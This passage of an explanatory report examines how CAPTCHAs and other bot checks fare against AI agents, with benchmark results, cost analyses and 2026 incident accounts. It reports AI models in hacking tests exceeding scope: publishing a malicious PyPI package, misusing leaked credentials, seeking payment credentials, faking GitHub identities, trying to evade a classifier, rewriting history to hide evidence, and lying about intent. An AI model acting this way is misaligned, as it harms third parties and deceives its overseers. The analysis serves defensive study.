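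Ousat and colleagues then changed the browser environment in steps, without changing how each agent typed and clicked. reCAPTCHA v3 gave every agent a score of 0.1 and rejected it until the environment was fully convincing. After that, it accepted nearly all of them, with scores of 0.7 or more. The few remaining failures came from agents that did not finish logging in.

Results for Turnstile were less consistent. Two agents passed once they had a more authentic browser, a third passed from the start, and a fourth never passed. Ousat and colleagues attribute the difference to how each agent's software enters text and clicks. Their finding that environment matters more than behaviour therefore holds well for reCAPTCHA but only partly for Turnstile.

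Four language models, each running in two agent frameworks, made 100 attempts per combination in the same convincing environment. Between 55 and 99 percent of the attempts ended in a completed login, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. The choice of model affected whether the agent finished the task, but not whether reCAPTCHA v3 accepted it. A better model has a better chance of getting past a puzzle, whereas a passive check can let through a fairly weak model if the browser looks right and stop a strong one if it does not.

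This helps explain the October benchmark, because a check that mostly judges the environment could catch nearly every visit by an undisguised AI agent and still miss a crude script in disguise. It also suggests that a single detection rate for "AI agents" is the wrong measure, since the same agent can score very differently in two browsers. These tests covered only one desktop browser, and the exact pattern may already have changed because suppliers can revise their secret formulas at any time.

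The main difficulty for oversight is that trust is attached to the browser, so whoever operates the browser benefits from it. If an assistant working in its user's everyday browser places an order the user never asked for, the visit looks to the site like the user's own. An agent that has set itself up on a newly rented server lacks that browser's history, and a passive check is much more likely to stop it. The check is therefore weakest against an agent that already has its user's access and misuses it.

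Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a particular device, so that an attacker cannot move it elsewhere. That would help against an outsider who has acquired a trusted browser environment, but not against an agent on the trusted device. Ousat and colleagues also want checks that can tell when software is operating a genuine account. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that behaviour contains enough information to detect this, at least for now. One likely reason for caution is that people also do things that look automated. For example, password managers fill in whole fields at once, and some disabled people use software that moves the pointer.

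### hCaptcha's case for keeping the puzzle

hCaptcha disputes the idea that CAPTCHAs have stopped working. In a February 2026 post, hCaptcha (2026) reported that sites regularly see 70 to 90 percent less attack traffic after they install its paid Enterprise product, even when they already had other filters. The company attributes this to constant change. It uses many kinds of puzzle at once, watches how often software solves each, and withdraws or alters any puzzle that starts to fail.

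hCaptcha's best argument for active puzzles concerns attacks spread over millions of home internet connections. If each connection makes only one or two requests a day, no single address builds up a bad reputation, so a passive check has less evidence to use. A puzzle still adds work to every request. hCaptcha therefore recommends active puzzles for sites under heavy attack, although it also sells passive checks.

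The company has an interest in the conclusion, and its evidence is thin. The post does not give the number of sites or the number of people who gave up, and it does not separate AI agents from scripts. Comparing traffic before and after installation can also mislead, because sites tend to buy protection when an attack is at its worst, and some of the traffic would have fallen away anyway. Other attackers may have moved to a less protected site.

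The figure, if accurate, is compatible with the October benchmark. Total attack volume depends mostly on bulk attackers, who give up when each attempt becomes too expensive. hCaptcha described ordinary people's use of browser agents as minimal in early 2026. So a product could stop 80 percent of bulk attacks and still miss nearly every visit by an agent running a single errand.

In tests by Ousat and colleagues, none of the off-the-shelf agents completed a login on pages protected by hCaptcha, which is some evidence that hCaptcha can stop agents. One agent with a dedicated solving component got past the easier setting but did not submit the form. However, the agents that the team hosted itself ran on GPT-4o, which had solved only 5.7 percent of the puzzles in Luo and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, so the result is a poor guide to how late-2026 models would do.

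### Real people turned away

None of these agent benchmarks measures how often the commercial checks reject real people in normal use, and the earlier Roundtable test included no human visitors. Some of the best data comes from a health survey that bots attacked in 2023. The survey asked parents and other carers in California about specialist care for children and offered a $30 gift card. It received 646 valid responses and 905 fraudulent ones. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* (Willard-Grace, Klima and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different checks separated the two.

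| Check | Fraudulent responses caught (%) | Valid responses flagged, out of 646 |
|---|---|---|
| Network address, strict evidence of fraud | 48.8 | 8 |
| Invisible reCAPTCHA | 51.5 | 0 |
| Survey platform's fraud score | 67.3 | 27 |
| Network address, any suspicious activity | 87.7 | 337 |

The two network-address rows come from the same service with different thresholds. The looser threshold caught far more fraud but also flagged more than half of the genuine respondents. The team had dropped visible CAPTCHAs from the survey because its own technically skilled staff kept failing them.

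reCAPTCHA's record of no false alarms is encouraging, though slightly flattering. Willard-Grace and colleagues did not know for certain which responses were fraudulent. They decided by looking at several warning signs together, and a reCAPTCHA flag was one of them, so a real person with a flag had a higher chance of ending up in the fraudulent group. The sample is also small. Zero false alarms among 646 people is consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.5 percent, which would mean thousands of people on a site with a million visitors.

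Even a much lower false-alarm rate can cause trouble when agents are rare. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* advertises a detection rate of 98.8 percent for agents and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent. If those figures are accurate, then on a site with 1,000,000 visits a day, 1 in 1,000 of them by agents, the check would flag 988 of the 1,000 agent visits and 1,998 of the 999,000 human visits. If the site blocked every flagged visit, about two-thirds of the blocked visits would be by people.

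In general, if agents make up a share $p$ of visits, the probability that a flagged visitor is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

In the example this is about 0.33. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, the site would turn away 9,990 people a day, and only 9 percent of the visitors it turned away would be agents. Catching more agents would barely help, because the check already catches nearly all of them. Only fewer false alarms or a larger share of agents among visitors would make a flag more reliable.

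When nearly all of a page's visitors are bots, the same arithmetic works in the site's favour, because a check can wrongly block only a few people. Ullrich put Turnstile on some pages of a security website (*Why we use CAPTCHAs*, 2026). Only one of about 300 requests passed, and he received few complaints from real visitors. He assumed that every failed request came from a bot, which may not be quite right, since some people leave without complaining.

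A site owner who wants to stop a flood of scripts can therefore justify a strict threshold much more easily than one who wants to catch an occasional agent. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises HUMAN Security's analysis of 2025 traffic, which found that agent traffic had grown very quickly but was still a tiny percentage of the total. The real share is uncertain because detection systems count only the automated traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026). A site cannot tell from its own records how many agents passed for people.

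## What passing costs, and how the arms race runs

The cost of passing a checkpoint often matters more than whether a visitor can pass it. A spammer can pay people to solve puzzles, and an agent's operator pays for each call to its model. If passing costs more than a fake account or a resold ticket will earn, the checkpoint protects the site even though anyone with money could get through.

On many sites, passing takes no effort. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which 65.3 percent of 21,491 sites let in all ten test bots. DataDome sells bot protection and benefits from such findings, but the result fits the low refusal rates that Gundelach and colleagues measured.

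### The market for solved puzzles

By 2010, paid human solvers had already turned the CAPTCHA into an economic barrier. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied both sides of the trade. They bought solutions from eight services over about five months. They also signed up as workers and, as customers, sent each puzzle they received back to the same service for its usual workers to solve.

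The CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 puzzles, and $2 was a common price. All but one got 86 to 89 percent of the answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents by 2010, because the services kept moving the work to wherever labour was cheapest. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) reported similar wages of 26 cents per 1,000 text puzzles and $1 per 1,000 image puzzles.

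In 2010, solving CAPTCHAs with software cost more than paying people to do it. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that writing solvers was "a big waste of time". They considered a hypothetical program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30 percent of the puzzles it tried. With human labour at 50 cents per 1,000 puzzles, the program would need 20 million correct answers, and so more than 65 million attempts, to pay for itself. Few programs lasted that long, because a site could detect software from a shift in its overall success rate and switch to a new puzzle.

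Motoyama and colleagues thought that the economics of CAPTCHAs favoured the defender, which is unusual in computer security. Normally the attacker writes new spam or viruses and the defender has the harder job of recognising them, but with CAPTCHAs the site produces the new variants and the attacker has to recognise them. They concluded that careful sites had largely won the contest against CAPTCHA-solving software, although a technological breakthrough could reverse this. They still saw a use for CAPTCHAs when attackers could hire cheap human labour, because CAPTCHAs hinder the attacker's business and so reduce the burden on the more expensive defences behind them.

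General-purpose AI models look a lot like that breakthrough. Attackers don't have to write a new program when the puzzle changes, so they avoid the $10,000 and pay only a fee per attempt. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a solved puzzle costs $c/p$ on average, and an attacker who cares only about money will use the model once $c/p$ falls below what a person charges to solve one.

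AI had not clearly become cheaper than human solvers by the end of 2025. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, estimated that GPT-5 could solve the easier types of puzzle for less than 10 cents each. They describe this as similar to the human price, which they put at 0.5 to 2 cents. But typical prices in the 2010 study were 0.1 to 0.2 cents, so a model that cost close to 10 cents would have been at least 50 times more expensive than a person. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* agrees that paying an AI company per query costs more than human solvers, but points out that attackers can avoid the fee by running models on their own computers. They would then pay only for hardware and electricity, so the human price advantage probably won't last.

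Like delay, these prices matter mainly in bulk: at 10 cents each, a million puzzles cost $100,000.

### The price of a phone number

Phone checks cost more to pass. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, reports that most platforms ask new users to confirm an account with a code sent by text message, and that a thriving market sells numbers that can receive the code. The researchers also built an index of prices on more than 500 platforms, described in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

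In the year to July 2025, one phone verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. An American or British phone number cost roughly a hundred times as much as a solved puzzle did in 2010. That price is a real obstacle to creating a million accounts, but it hardly matters to someone who wants ten. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post.

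A working account costs more than the advertised price because many purchased numbers fail. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If both charged the same, a working account from the worse provider would cost over four times as much. The researchers attributed much of the difference to physical SIM cards, because platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers but struggle to tell these SIM cards from an ordinary customer's.

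The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules, and they argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage fake accounts elsewhere. But their data suggest that strict rules in one country do little for a platform that accepts numbers from everywhere. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country works just as well in another, so buyers can use numbers from wherever they are cheapest.

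### What three tries are worth

Most sites let a visitor try again after a mistake. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle with probability $p$ and each try is independent of the others. It fails all of $k$ tries with probability $(1-p)^k$, so it passes at least once with probability

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With three tries, an agent that solves 40 percent of puzzles passes 78 percent of the time, and one that solves 60 percent passes 94 percent. To keep an agent's chance of passing within three tries below 5 percent, a site needs a puzzle that the agent solves less than 1.7 percent of the time.

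COGNITION uses this formula to judge which puzzles still work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave seven model configurations 378 puzzles of 18 types from Luo and colleagues' collection. On average, the models solved 42.3 percent with the original instructions and 43.4 percent with instructions rewritten to suit them. The team counted a type as broken if the models averaged more than 40 percent on it with both sets of instructions. Eleven types met that threshold, and the team also treated a twelfth as broken because it came close. The models averaged under 20 percent on the other six, which included adding up dice, clicking icons in order, and marking the end of a winding path. Each solved puzzle of these six types cost 10 to 100 times as much as one of the broken types.

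The 40 percent threshold is a generous working convention. A puzzle counts as unbroken if a solver passes it just under 40 percent of the time, yet that solver will succeed nearly four times in five if the site allows three tries.

Allowing fewer tries doesn't change the average bill for model calls, which stays at $c/p$ per success. It makes the attacker start again more often, perhaps from a new network address. If each fresh start costs $s$, the full price of a success is

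$$\frac{c}{p}+\frac{s}{1-(1-p)^k}.$$

For an agent that solves 40 percent of puzzles, cutting the limit from three tries to one raises the average number of fresh starts needed per success from about 1.3 to 2.5. This increase hardly matters unless clean addresses are expensive.

The formula can err in either direction because real attempts are seldom independent. For example, Motoyama and colleagues noted that many forums blocked an address after five to seven wrong answers. After a block, the chance of success is zero, however good the solver is.

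Putting a benchmark's overall score into the formula is a mistake, because it overstates how often repeated tries succeed whenever an agent's ability varies between sites. For example, an agent that solves 40 percent of puzzles overall might solve 80 percent on half the sites it visits and none on the rest. Three tries would then get it through on 49.6 percent of sites, not the 78 percent that the formula gives for the average. Extra tries don't help where the agent has no chance, and they add little where it would have passed anyway.

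Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could learn from its mistakes. They let it look back at its earlier reasoning and answers, but told it only whether each answer had passed. The test covered nine hard types of puzzle, with five rounds of up to three tries for each type. GPT-5 succeeded in 24.4 percent of rounds, more than the 21.0 percent the formula predicted. The team concluded that memory did not change which puzzles were hard.

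That may be right, but the evidence is weak. It consists of 11 successes in 45 rounds, and the averages match closely because large errors cancel out. On puzzles where the solver picks out the squares containing an object, the formula predicted a success rate of 65.7 percent, and GPT-5 succeeded in 40 percent. On puzzles that require rotating an object to match a direction, the formula predicted zero because GPT-5 had solved none of them in the earlier test, but this time it succeeded in two rounds out of five. Whenever the measured rate is zero, the formula predicts that the model will always fail, and a small sample can't justify that prediction.

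### Changing the puzzle

COGNITION's advice to defenders follows from what the models got wrong. They often clicked in the wrong place, as in Song and colleagues' tests, or miscounted small objects in a cluttered picture. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore advise sites to:

1. ask for a precise location instead of a choice between squares;
2. add some counting or simple arithmetic;
3. combine several such demands in one puzzle where they need stronger protection;
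4. check that people can still solve the result, watch the success rate, and keep changing the pictures and instructions.

They tried this on a puzzle in which the solver had to select every square containing a certain animal, which the best models solved more than 95 percent of the time. In the new version, the solver had to click within 15 pixels of each visible eye, and some animals showed only one. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.3 percent. The team describes this as well below its 40 percent line, but by its own formula, three tries would raise the rate to 55 percent.

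The new puzzle, like the hard variants in Song and colleagues' benchmark, has no human pass rate for comparison. The team expects people to find it natural, which is plausible for someone with good eyesight and a mouse, but the team's fourth recommendation is to check whether they do.

Such a redesign may not hold for long. Wang, Zhu and colleagues considered their hard types good candidates for long-term use, and GPT-5 solved only 10 percent of the ones that involve clicking icons in order. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving 55.5 percent of the icon puzzles in Song and colleagues' benchmark. At that rate, an agent given three independent tries would pass 91 percent of the time. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of progress.

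*Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a September 2026 study which found that solvers can recover after defenders change their puzzles. This weakens the advantage sites had in 2010, when a new puzzle could make an expensive program worthless overnight. Sites can still use AI to change their puzzles faster than before, but their human visitors have to deal with every change too.

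### What harder puzzles cost people

The best measurements of how long CAPTCHAs take people predate today's agents. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid online workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. Ticking a box took a median of 3.7 seconds, while Google's picture grids typically took 15 to 26 seconds. A thousand picture grids would therefore take visitors four to seven hours in total, while an attacker could buy the same thousand answers for a dollar or two.

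On hCaptcha's picture puzzles, people's accuracy fell from 81.4 percent on the easy setting to 70.6 percent on the difficult one, but on Google's it stayed at about 81 percent. Retries let most people pass, just as they help agents. Somebody who is right 70.6 percent of the time passes within three tries about 97 percent of the time. If the site allowed only one try, 29 percent of people would fail.

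In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started, or 30 percent, gave up before the end. They were solving ten puzzles in a row for small sums, so that rate doesn't apply to a shop with one puzzle at the checkout. Pay had no consistent effect. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate among people who were filling in sign-up forms, but raised it by half among people who had joined just to solve CAPTCHAs.

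People took 26.7 percent longer on average to solve a puzzle when it interrupted a sign-up form than when solving puzzles was the whole task, which suggests that laboratory timings underestimate how long CAPTCHAs take in ordinary use. Solving time also rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, or about 3.6 seconds between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

*Dazed & Confused* (2023) estimated that people had spent, in total, 497 million hours on Google's distorted-text puzzles and another 322 million on the version that followed. Both figures are based on an assumed 100 million puzzles a day, so they give only a rough indication of scale.

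CAPTCHAs burden disabled people the most. In an earlier study that Searles and colleagues cite, people took an average of 9.8 seconds to solve distorted text and 28.4 seconds to solve the audio alternative. United Nations University reports that up to half of the people who try an audio puzzle give up, and that people with tremors or limited dexterity struggle to click small targets or drag sliders. CAPTCHAs came first in a list of the web's most problematic features, which the University of Rochester reproduces from WebAIM's survey of people who use screen readers (software that reads pages aloud). WebAIM cautions that its samples are not controlled and may not represent all screen-reader users.

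COGNITION's recommended design makes CAPTCHAs even less accessible. A 15-pixel target excludes many people with tremors, and a blind visitor cannot look for an animal's eyes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for accessible alternatives. But attackers can choose those alternatives too, so they must be as hard for software as the puzzles they replace.

### How much traffic is automated

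Site owners accept these burdens because so many of their visitors are programs. Published figures for the share of bots differ widely, mainly because companies count different things. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Cloudflare finding that bots made 57.5 percent of requests for web pages in June 2026. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) also uses Cloudflare's data but counts web requests of every kind, and it puts the bot share at 35.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1 percent a year earlier. The share is lower in this broader count because a person's browser fetches pictures, scripts and fonts along with each page, while many bots fetch only the page.

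Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) estimates that more than 53 percent of web traffic was automated in 2025, up from 51 percent the year before. Thales (2026), Imperva's parent company, attributes 40 percentage points of that to bad bots and 13 to harmless automation. Imperva and Cloudflare both sell protection against bots and see only part of the web, but there is little doubt that the automated share is rising. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that in HUMAN Security's data for 2025, automated traffic grew by more than 23 percent and human traffic by about 3 percent.

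Very little of this traffic comes from agents that open accounts or place orders. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that 52 percent of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for collecting AI training data, yet they present non-human traffic passing 50 percent as a milestone for agents. A site that responds to the headline figures with harder puzzles mostly hinders crawlers and bulk scripts.

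### Charging computation instead

Proof-of-work gates require work from the visitor's computer but nothing from the visitor. The site sends a random string, and the computer has to find a number that, when combined with the string and run through a standard scrambling function, gives a result beginning with $d$ zeros in binary. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the computer tries one number after another and needs about $2^d$ attempts on average. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

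Each extra zero doubles the work, so the site can adjust the difficulty, an ability von Ahn and colleagues found lacking in CAPTCHAs. This works however capable AI models become, because the task requires no intelligence. For the same reason, it can't test whether a visitor is human.

The price is also low. If the calculation takes one second and a rented processor costs 4 cents an hour, a million page loads would cost an attacker about $11. To match human solvers at $1 per 1,000, the calculation would have to run for 90 seconds. A phone with a tenth of the processor's speed would need 15 minutes, so a person with an old phone would wait much longer than an agent on a fast server. United Nations University likewise warns that proof-of-work falls hardest on low-powered mobile devices.

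## What checkpoints did when agents went out of bounds

In benchmarks, agents are instructed to get past checkpoints. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published accounts of agents that met checkpoints on real websites while doing things nobody had authorised. The most detailed account concerns PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software.

### The PyPI incident

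In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, a type of exercise known as "capture-the-flag". It had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected, and the model reached the real internet at about its 30th action. As is usual in such tests, it ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

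In the exercise, the model read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI. By about action 70 of 1,881, it had decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's computers to run it. It published the package at about action 1,400.

Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to get into that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.

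### Where the time went

The model needed an account to publish on PyPI, and an email address to open the account. It needed a phone number to get an email address, as Anthropic explained in its first report on the case, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). PyPI's registration page also had bot protection.

The model published the package about 1,330 actions after forming the plan, a span that covers 71 percent of the session. Anthropic writes that the model spent most of the session trying to upload the package, which included registering email accounts and searching for phone numbers. Anthropic's timeline assigns actions 85 to 300 to email providers and 300 to 560 to the search for a phone number and money, but labels nothing between 560 and 1,395. It therefore documents only about 475 actions at the sign-up barriers, though the true number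 is probably much higher.

Press reports differ on how many transcript pages the CAPTCHA took up. Anthropic's action numbers are a safer measure of the overall delay, because page counts depend on the layout and on how much the model wrote at each step. But the action numbers don't resolve the disagreement, because the timeline doesn't separate the CAPTCHA from the other barriers.

A phone number requirement delayed the model but didn't stop it, contrary to headlines that said it was stumped. The model found no free number and failed to get the money for a paid one, so it never passed that check. But it then backtracked and managed to register without a number, so the check didn't protect PyPI.

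The price that stopped the model was probably tiny, judging by the University of Cambridge team's figure of 26 cents for an American phone verification. Anyone with a bank card could have paid it, but the model had no money. This kind of charge tests an agent's budget rather than its ability, and it would hardly hinder an agent that can spend its user's money.

The phone requirement also led to more misconduct. To pay for a number, the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. It would have had no reason to do either if the email providers had let it register.

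Nobody was watching the run, so nobody used the delay to stop it. Anthropic estimates that the runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If each of the model's actions took about the same time, the steps between plan and publication, including the barriers, took roughly 7 to 24 hours, which would have been ample time for a person to intervene. Anthropic discovered the incident on July 24, in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that it began after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's own models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

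The sites that caused the delay were in a poor position to report the problem. An email provider may have logged a series of failed registrations, but it could hardly have known that they came from a misconfigured test, or whom to contact. By contrast, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode that involves someone who can intervene. A classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, and after three blocks in a row the tool asks the user whether to approve the action. Anthropic later ran the classifier on the transcript and found that it would have blocked 66 percent of the model's actions. In a few replays, the model often tried to get around the blocks, but it made only fairly simple changes, and the classifier blocked the new attempts too.

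PyPI's own security systems automatically removed the package after the sign-up checks had failed to stop it, without having to determine whether the publisher was human. The removal came too late to protect the vendor whose database the model had entered.

In the other three incidents, the models broke into existing systems, largely through weak or exposed credentials and entry points that required no login. A checkpoint on a sign-up page doesn't prevent that kind of break-in. Mythos 5 met so much friction because its plan happened to depend on opening new accounts.

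### A warning that the model explained away

PyPI's bot protection gave the model evidence that it was on the real internet. At action 81, the model wrote in its reasoning that the protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it considered whether the internet was real or simulated. It wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but concluded that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's July report, it based this on not recognising the authorities vouching for its secure connections, which were genuine, and on the systems giving the year as 2026.

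This brief doubt was unusual. Anthropic searched the model's reasoning for places where it clearly took new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet, and found only three, including this one. Yet the model could recognise such evidence. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to other copies of the model, without the history of the run, the copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems.

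Later barriers did not revive the model's doubt about whether it was in a simulation. By then it was treating each obstacle as part of an elaborate exercise. While looking for a phone number, it speculated that the simulation might include a simulated text-message service. It also wondered whether a cryptocurrency payment processor might have a button for simulating a payment.

To test if a delay led the model to reconsider, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88 percent of answers. The rate fell to around 60 percent at action 170 and about 15 percent by action 250, and it was near zero when the model published the package.

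The model became less willing to admit the risk as it worked, even though it had more than enough time to reconsider. The sharpest fall came while it was trying one email provider after another. This doesn't prove that the barriers caused the fall, because any long stretch of work might have had the same effect.

In a replay from action 81, Anthropic asked the model for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5 percent. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 2 percent or less. It said that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act, and that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. A phone check is weaker than an identity check, so the original run did not exactly break this rule. But a model that has decided it is in a simulation can dismiss almost any check as fake.

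In July, Anthropic attributed the incident mainly to a false belief and called it closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that explanation and described the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some support to the later explanation. Of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, 44 showed internal signs that it represented those surroundings as real. Anthropic considers this evidence weak because the tools can produce false explanations.

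A clearer sign on the registration page might give an honestly mistaken model the evidence it needs to correct its mistake, but a model that is reasoning towards a justification for continuing may explain away that evidence too.

### Replays with clearer evidence

Anthropic tested this by editing what the model had just seen at chosen points in the transcript, then restarting it from there. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, so the replays didn't affect any real systems.

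In one experiment, Anthropic added technical details, such as security certificates, that made the systems look more clearly real or more clearly fake. When evidence that the systems were real was added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. In one replay, the model said that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

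An unambiguous statement worked much better. When Anthropic added a line to a system's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not part of the exercise, the model never used its original route to upload the package. In 22 percent of the replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Anthropic also tested a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 percent when one turn of its own work came after the reminder, and 40 percent when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model continues what it is doing largely because it has already begun.

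A CAPTCHA is more like the technical details than the plain statement. It suggests that the site is real and guards against bots, but it contains no explicit message that the site is real or that the agent has strayed from its task. Solving it also takes several actions, so if its effect faded as quickly as the reminder's did, much of that effect would be gone by the time the agent submitted an answer. The effect would probably also be weaker from the start, because the reminder came from the user and a CAPTCHA comes from a stranger's website.

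Anthropic's experiments on another of the four incidents tested measures closer to those a site could take itself. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. The model identified the company as real but treated it as a willing participant in the exercise. Anthropic replayed the attack with different additions to the transcript and counted how often the model still engaged with the company's systems.

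| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data (%) | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned for weaknesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Notice from the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| Note in the user's message that access is prohibited | 0 | 0 |

The registration record gave Opus 4.7 information it already had and barely changed its behaviour. The notice contradicted the model's assumption that it had permission, and reduced the more harmful actions by nine-tenths. Mythos 5 had concluded that the whole internet was fake. These results suggest that a signal works when it addresses the assumption an agent is relying on. A human-verification check addresses neither model's assumption, because it tests whether the visitor is a person and doesn't establish whether the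 site is real or whether the agent may use it.

These replays are limited because they all start from a transcript in which the model has already begun to go wrong, which may encourage it to continue. The original instructions also told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, which gave it an excuse that an agent in ordinary use would lack. An assistant booking a flight, for example, knows that the airline's website is real. Anthropic considers this kind of behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

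Later models behaved better. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 always declined to go ahead and Claude Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85 percent of replays, compared with about 23 percent for Mythos 5. In new simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those exercises, so the rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere.

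### Fake accounts on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted hacking exercises in 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these came from nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

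In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used accounts in their names to press a maintainer to accept the code. The agent got past GitHub's bot detection to open the accounts, The Record reported in *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

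The accounts were useful to the agent because people on GitHub tend to assume that an account belongs to a person, so several accounts praising a change look like several people who have read it. A checkpoint that lets an agent through can therefore do harm by making the agent's account look more trustworthy than it should.

The agent also left public messages explaining how other agents could reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. Bot detection at registration checks only whoever opens the account, so the later agents could skip it.

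GitHub's restrictions did help AISI notice the agent's behaviour, though nobody had planned this. The agent got around some of them using a method that sent unusual traffic out of AISI's own systems, and on the morning of July 28 this traffic set off a security alert. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour.

Detection was partly luck, because the alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, which was not designed to supervise the evaluation. A less noticeable workaround might not have triggered it. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, so some of it went unnoticed for about three days.

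People stopped the malicious code itself when a GitHub user publicly identified it and a maintainer refused to approve it. In response, the agent rewrote its submission's history to remove the evidence and claimed that it had included the malicious part by accident. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. As with PyPI, reviewers protected the project by examining the code, and they did not have to work out whether its author was human.

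AISI later ran its own replays, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), restarting the model just before it submitted the malicious code. The researchers added up to 16 details to the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task. These details indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. With about four of them, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

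This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement always closed off the original upload route. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to its plan. Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of past work, when the model was about to carry out an attack it had already prepared. That would fit the momentum effect, but the two teams used different scenarios and did not test this explanation directly.

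Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was an AI. One of its reasons was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. A human-verification check gives a site some evidence about its visitors but gives visitors no comparable evidence about the people they are dealing with.

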